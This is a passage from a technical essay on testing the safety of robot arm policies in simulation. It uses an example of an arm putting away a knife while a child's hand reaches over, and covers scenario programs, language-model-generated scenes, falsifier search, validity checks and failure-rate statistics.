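hand = new ChildHand at (hand_x, -0.35, 1.0), with behavior ReachOver(arrival)

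record knife.gapToHand as gap
record knife.held as held
```

The library would have to supply the counter, the drawer, the object classes, the command that moves the hand, and the behaviour that runs the policy. VerifAI's sampler picks the three marked values before each run.

The rule is that the blade and the hand stay at least 0.15 m apart while the arm holds the knife:

always (held → gap ≥ 0.15)

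The score is the smallest gap between the hand and the blade while the arm holds the knife, minus 0.15 m. In one run, the hand arrives after 5 seconds at the far end of the counter and comes within 0.31 m of the blade, so the score is +0.16. In another run, the hand arrives after 2.8 seconds, close to the arm's path, and the gap shrinks to 0.09 m, so the score is −0.06 and the scene is a counterexample.

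The gap has to be the distance between the surfaces of the blade and the hand, but Scenic's "distance from" measures between the centres of objects. If the knife is 20 cm long and the hand 10 cm, the point of the blade can touch the fingertips when the centres are 15 cm apart, and a monitor that used centres would report that the arm had followed the rule.

### Three ways to divide the work

The three designs differ in what the language model decides. The last column assumes 200 simulations, with the alternating design revising its program after every 50.

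| Design | Language model chooses | Numerical search chooses | Calls to the model, without repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, then search | The program, including its ranges | The three values for each run | 1 |
| Model as searcher | The three values for each run | Nothing | 200 |
| Alternating | The program, revised between rounds | The three values for each run | 4 |

*Write, then search* is the simplest way to combine them. The tester can read and correct the program before any simulation, and the search then runs without waiting for the language model. But the falsifier can only try values within the ranges the model wrote. If the model had written 4 to 6 seconds for the hand's arrival, the falsifier could not have tried 2.8 seconds.

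With the *model as searcher*, a person supplies a fixed program and the language model uses the past scores to pick the next three values, as LLM-Falsifier does for control systems. For only three values, though, a numerical search is probably good enough and much faster.

In the *alternating* design, the falsifier searches one version of the program, and the software returns the counterexamples and near misses to the model. The model then revises the program, for example by adding a cereal box that hides the hand from the camera. This is the only design in which test results can lead to a new kind of scene.

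The software could call the model after every simulation or only occasionally. *Efficient Robot Design with Multi-Objective Black-Box Optimization and Large Language Models* (2025) tested occasional calls on a different problem, robot design. A numerical optimiser chose most of the designs, and GPT-4o suggested one after every 5, 10 or 50 steps. Telling the model to analyse the parameters led to better average results on all three sets of targets than asking only for general step-by-step reasoning (10.3, 14.4 and 16.3, against 8.9, 13.9 and 14.7; higher is better). With five runs per setting and standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.3, these differences could be due to chance. The model also suggested designs only within a fixed space, so the study doesn't test whether a model can usefully change that space.

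### ReGen: from a behaviour to a situation

*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with what the robot does and uses a language model to suggest what could have caused it, whereas most scenario proposers start with a situation and let the robot react. If a car stops abruptly, there might be a jaywalker in front of it or an ambulance behind. For a robot arm that turns on a tap, the model suggested rinsing a dish, watering a plant and thawing frozen vegetables.

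ReGen builds each situation in four steps:

1. The model proposes events that could have caused the behaviour. It can then propose causes of those causes.
2. In a separate call, it discards implausible links, such as a car stopping because of a jaywalker in another city.
3. It adds objects and their properties, using only objects that the simulator has.
4. It writes a program of conditions that must hold in order, and a constraint solver finds positions and speeds that satisfy them.

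For manipulation, Nguyen and colleagues took ten tasks from RoboGen, an earlier system that generates robot tasks, and asked the language model for five situations per task. Of the 50 situations, 38 (76 percent) worked, though the paper reports 78 percent. Most of the others failed because the language model had misjudged an object's moving parts, for example by asking the arm to open a shelf unit whose 3D model doesn't open.

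The 38 situations scored 0.66 for diversity, compared with 0.55 for the ten original tasks. The score compares written descriptions, so "open the door to let the pet in" and "open the door to pick up a delivery" count as different, although the arm may make the same movement in both. Such differences help a falsifier only if they change what the robot has to do.

The manipulation scenes were also static. ReGen could put a dog outside the door but couldn't make it walk in, so in this setup the child's hand would lie motionless on the counter. In driving, where other road users can move, Nguyen and colleagues compared ReGen's collision rates with ChatScene's in four types of traffic situation. ReGen's rate was clearly higher in one (83 against 70 percent) and within two percentage points of ChatScene's in the other three. For this test, people manually converted ReGen's driving scenarios into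 Scenic.

ReGen's solver looks for values that fit the story, so it would accept any arrival time at which the hand meets the moving knife. A falsifier would keep searching for the arrival time with the smallest gap between hand and knife. The solver's conditions could define which scenes count as "a child reaches over while the arm carries the knife", and the falsifier could search among those scenes.

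Working backwards could also help a tester who has no hazard in mind. The tester could describe a movement the arm actually makes, such as swinging the blade over the front edge of the kitchen counter, and ask why someone might have a hand there.

### HolidayFactory: scenes that depend on the judge

A tester who collects hundreds of proposals can't inspect every scene, so another language model might judge the scenes instead. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), by Holiday Robotics, shows how much the choice of judge matters. The software it describes generates simulated workplaces for factory robots, such as a cell where a robot loads metal parts into a machine tool.

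A language model first writes a plan of the work and then a specification of the scene. At both stages, ordinary code runs fixed checks, such as whether the scene contains every required object and whether any objects overlap by more than 5 mm. If the candidate passes, a language model in a separate call judges whether it suits the task. If it fails these checks, the first model receives the errors and tries again.

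The researchers ran two models on the same ten tasks, first with each model judging its own work and then with Claude Opus 5.5 judging both:

| Model that built the scenes | Judge | Runs with a scene that passed the fixed checks | Runs with an accepted scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Itself | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Itself | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
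| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

When the models judged their own work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 appeared to be seven times as successful as the other model. With a shared judge, the two tied. Chance and the judge's feedback may explain part of the change, because the models built new scenes for the second comparison, with one run per task. But the researchers also gave finished scenes to different judges, and a stricter judge rejected machine-loading and packaging scenes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had accepted. The judges disagreed about simple shapes standing in for missing equipment and about gaps between objects and their supports.

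No person checked which scenes were suitable, so the judges' strictness doesn't show that they were accurate. They read catalogue descriptions, not images, and could miss a teapot standing in for a vice. In the knife example, a judge like this might accept a plain metal bar labelled "knife". If the monitor measures the gap from a blade that the 3D model doesn't have, the scores are meaningless.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* also gives evidence on what to return to a model between rounds. In an experiment on generating single objects, such as crates and racks, 12 of 32 first attempts failed. When the model received the measured errors, it fixed 11 of the 12 in one revision. It fixed two when told only that the object had failed, and four when it started again from scratch. This experiment concerned repairing objects, but it suggests that an alternating design should return details of each failure,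 such as "The blade came within 0.09 m at 3.1 seconds, while the arm was turning towards the drawer", as well as a list of failed scenes.

The average revision run took 12 minutes with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 27 with GPT-6.1 Sol. At about 20 seconds per simulated robot task, a falsifier could run 36 to 81 simulations in that time, so it makes sense to call the model after a round of searching rather than after every result.

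### What researchers have joined so far

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no published system for robot manipulation that combines a language model, a scenario program and a falsifier. Several systems combine two of the three or come close.

LIBERO-Infinity combines a Scenic program with a cross-entropy search, but ordinary software rather than a language model writes the program from a task file. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the program. A user describes a scene in a chat, the model writes code with random functions that choose and place objects, and the software turns that code into thousands of scenes within minutes. Another model watches the robot and scores it. The random functions vary the scenes but don't steer them towards ones where the robot fails.

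*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong search but no scenario program. Its tool, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe the positions of objects, the camera, the light and the colours. The optimiser draws scenes from a bell curve and shifts the curve towards scenes that score well. A scene scores well if the policy often fails in it, or if few difficult scenes have yet produced a similar pattern of activity inside the policy's network at the start of the run. The second condition keeps the search from repeatedly returning the same failure.

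Driving research has come closer to this combination. *AutoODD* (2025) lists systems that turn English into checked Scenic code, and others that revise a scene after each test with a mixture of large and small changes. ChatScene comes close to *write, then search* because it narrows the ranges in its Scenic programs towards crashes, but it doesn't return those crashes to the language model to get a new hazard.

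The evidence for combining all three components is therefore indirect. Each link between them has worked in some setting, but nobody appears to have measured whether the whole loop finds robot arm failures that a person using Scenic and a random sampler would miss.

### Checks before a failure counts

A negative score can have many causes other than a dangerous policy, so a failure from the knife program should count only after five checks.

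**The program compiles.** This check catches the simplest mistakes that language models make in Scenic. Giving the model less to write can prevent some of them. In *PlannerForge* (2026), a driving system, the model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as traffic density, and ordinary software builds the map and the traffic. If the model enters an invalid value, the software uses a default. That keeps the test running, but it can change the test without anyone noticing. For example, if the default arrival time were 10 seconds, the child would reach over after the knife was in the drawer.

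To check that the program can generate scenes, the tester samples perhaps 100 and looks at how many draws the sampler rejected and why. If the sampler rejected every scene with the knife on the left because the knife overlapped a toaster, the program covers only half the counter.

**Objects rest stably.** *HolidayFactory 1.0* accepts a gap of up to 1 cm between an object and its support, so a knife hovering slightly above the counter would pass its static check and then drop when the simulation starts. *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead loads the scene into Isaac Sim after every change and measures how far the objects move. The software rejects a placement that makes any object unstable and returns that result to the language model, which can choose a smaller object or another spot.

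A falsifier will find impossible scenes, such as one where an object lies beyond the arm's reach, so the tester should check that a reference controller can do the task safely in the same scene. The reference controller has to put the knife away while keeping the blade at least 0.15 m from the hand, and it shouldn't know the hand's path in advance. Suppose the hand first becomes visible 0.20 m from the blade and moves towards it at 0.4 m/s. The arm has 0.125 seconds before the gap falls below 0.15 m. A planner that knows the hand's whole path can wait elsewhere, but an arm that takes 0.25 seconds to react can't keep the required distance from that position. The tester may still want to count this as a failure, because a cautious arm wouldn't carry a knife past a hidden corner. But it needs a different fix from a failure in which the arm detected the hand and kept moving.

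Two shortcuts for checking that a task is possible don't suit safety rules. Zhao and colleagues run the policy four times in each scene and, if all four runs fail, give the scene a failure rate of zero because it may be impossible. This is reasonable for them because they want successful runs to retrain the policy on. But if the arm broke the knife rule 90 percent of the time in some scene, all four runs would fail with a probability of 66 percent, and the search would then discard one of the most dangerous scenes it had found. In RedVLA, Zhang and colleagues check that the task is possible after they first place the risky object. When the search then moves the object, they assume that the task is still possible because nothing else has changed. That assumption would be false if a hand moved in front of the drawer.

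To check that the rule classifies known runs correctly, the tester needs recordings that a person has labelled, including difficult cases. In one, the hand might come close before the arm has picked up the knife. In another, the hand might be 9 cm from the handle but 20 cm from the blade. Neither case breaks the rule as written.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* shows why this check has to be separate from the others. Language models wrote programs to judge whether a robot had moved a crate from a pallet to a conveyor. The software tested each program, partly by running it with the robot switched off to see whether it still reported a completed job. Letting the models revise their programs after these tests raised the number that passed from 6 of 12 to all 12. But the revisions corrected none of the programs' 21 wrong verdicts on labelled recordings. Those errors came from misunderstandings of the task,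 which tests of the code can't detect.

The models did better when they first generated clarifying questions, such as whether the job ends when the crate touches the belt or when it enters the X-ray machine. Their verdicts then matched all the labels the researchers assessed. The study used only one task and 15 recordings, and software answered the questions in place of a person. For the knife, a similar question might be whether the arm "holds" the knife while the blade still rests on the counter.

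The tester should also confirm that the intended hazard occurred. In the knife example, a run tests the rule only if the hand crosses the edge while the arm is holding the knife. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) disturb simulated robots, for instance by delaying their commands or making a gripper open too early. Their software checks that the disturbance took effect before it evaluates a run. In their main experiment, they tried 74 combinations of task, policy and disturbance and got valid evidence for 63. They also found 82 valid runs in which the robot broke a safety rule and still completed its task.

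These checks also change which scenes a failure rate covers. If the tester finds that a fifth of the scenes are impossible and removes them, the rate applies only to scenes that the reference controller can handle.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

Suppose the arm breaks the rule in 1 percent of the scenes that the knife program generates. The chance that 200 random runs all miss the problem is

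0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, or about 13 percent.

If the arm fails in 1 percent of runs, 200 runs would produce two failures on average, but about one team in seven or eight would see none and might conclude that the arm was safe. Reducing the chance of seeing no failures to 1 percent takes 459 runs.

After 300 random runs without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate just under that limit, an arm that puts away a knife once a day, with a child reaching over each time, could come too close to the child three or four times a year. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

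### Correcting for a guided search

The share of failing runs in a guided search must be reweighted, as in importance sampling, to give a failure rate. Suppose the arm breaks the rule only if the hand arrives between 2.50 and 3.05 seconds and crosses one 10 cm stretch of the edge. The first condition covers a tenth of the program's range of arrival times and the second covers a tenth of its range of crossing points, so together they cover 1 percent of the combined range.

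An early search identifies a suspicious region twice as wide as the failure region in both directions, so it covers 4 percent of the scenes. The tester then runs 200 new simulations, 100 from the whole program and 100 from the suspicious region. On average, the first 100 include one failure, and the other 100 include 25 because a quarter of the suspicious region leads to failure. Pooling the runs gives 26 failures in 200, or 13 percent, although the true rate is 1 percent.

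To correct this, the tester divides how likely the program is to generate a scene by how likely the test was to draw it. Within the suspicious region, the test draws scenes 13 times as often as the program would: half the runs come from the whole program, which contributes 0.5, and the other half squeeze into 4 percent of the space, which contributes 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5. Each failure there counts as 1/13:

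26 × (1/13) / 200 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

The estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for 200 purely random runs. Random testing would need about 3,000 runs to be as precise.

The correction relies on the runs drawn from the whole program. Outside the suspicious region, the test draws scenes half as often as the program would, so a failure there would count double and add one percentage point to the estimate. If the tester had drawn all 200 scenes from the suspicious region, the test could not have found failures elsewhere, and no weighting could correct for that.

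This calculation needs the probability of drawing each scene, which many searches don't provide. The cross-entropy method changes its distribution during the search, so the software has to record the distribution behind each draw. Bayesian optimisation usually picks the one scene that looks best, so there is no probability to divide by. Q-DEG restarts its search from scenes with high failure rates and repairs invalid scenes by changing them as little as possible. If a bowl should be next to a plate but is too far away, the repair moves it just close enough, so many repaired scenes end up at the limit of "next to". The simplest solution is to use the guided search to find failures, then estimate the failure rate using a separate set of draws from the program.

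### Probabilities that a model made up

Even a perfect estimate describes only the scenes the program generates. In the knife program, the hand is equally likely to arrive at any time from 0.5 to 6 seconds because the language model or the tester wrote that range, not because anyone measured when children reach for counters.

The same arm can have very different failure rates if the arrival times change. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

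| Arrival time of the hand | Chance of arriving between 2.50 and 3.05 s | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any time from 0.5 to 6 s, equally likely | 10% | 1% |
| Bell curve around 3 s, standard deviation 0.5 s | 38% | 3.8% |
| Bell curve around 5 s, standard deviation 0.5 s | 0.005% | About 1 in 200,000 |

The second row might describe children who reach out because the moving arm has caught their attention, and the third row might describe children who wait until the arm has nearly finished. A language model could give a plausible reason for either. Running more simulations would estimate each rate more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right, so a 95 percent confidence interval around the 1 percent rate would give a false impression of certainty.

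The program also puts a child's hand in every scene. If a child reaches over during one knife task in 500, a 1 percent failure rate with a hand present means one such failure in 50,000 knife tasks overall. The one-in-500 rate would have to come from observing kitchens. If a language model supplied it, the final figure would be no better than that guess.

A tester without such data can still report how the failure rate depends on the arrival time, for example that the arm fails in a tenth of the scenes where the hand arrives between 2.50 and 3.05 seconds. If someone later measures real arrival times, the tester can reweight the old runs instead of simulating new ones, as long as those runs cover the times that occur in practice.

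### Hazards outside the program

The main objection to searching a scenario program is that the search can only find hazards the program can express. Suppose the knife lies on a tea towel that hangs over the edge of the counter. The child pulls the towel, and the knife slides towards the child. No combination of arrival time, hand position and knife position produces this scene, so searching for longer would not help.

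*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. A rule about the distance between the arm and the pitcher wouldn't detect this, because it doesn't represent the cord.

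The knife rule has the same weakness, because it applies only while the arm holds the knife. If the tester added a towel to the program, the monitor would still ignore a knife that slid off the counter before the arm picked it up. The tester would also have to widen the rule and then check it against new labelled runs.

An alternating design can answer this objection by widening the program between rounds. The software can show the language model what the program contains and prompt it for other ways the blade could come near the hand. ReGen's method of working back from an outcome to its causes suits this question. If the model suggests the towel, it can add it to the program, and the falsifier can then search over how far the towel hangs down and when the child pulls it.

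How much this helps depends on the simulator. ReGen drops suggestions that need objects the simulator lacks, such as a user's proposal for a fallen tree in a driving simulator that had no tree. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, missing objects blocked most of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs. Even when the software could generate new objects, none of the ten runs ended in an accepted scene. Two did when the prompt also made the model state what each object had to be able to do. Some of the remaining tasks had requirements that the scene format couldn't express. A towel that slides, folds and drags a knife with it is hard to simulate, and replacing it with a rigid sheet would make the result meaningless.

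The model may also never propose the towel. Counterexamples could even make this less likely, because a list of scenes with hands and knives tends to lead to more of them. The tester could ask for some proposals without showing the model any earlier failures. It also helps to keep the old program and re-run its counterexamples after each revision, since a model that rewrites the program to add a towel might remove the hand in the process.

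Testers could measure how well the reply works by building a simulated kitchen with a known hazard that the first program leaves out, then recording whether the loop finds it and after how many rounds. To check that the hazard caused the failure, Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and the pitcher the same, and changing only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. For the knife, the towel would lie under the blade in one scene and beside it in the other. If the knife slides towards the child only in the first scene, the loop has found the planted hazard.
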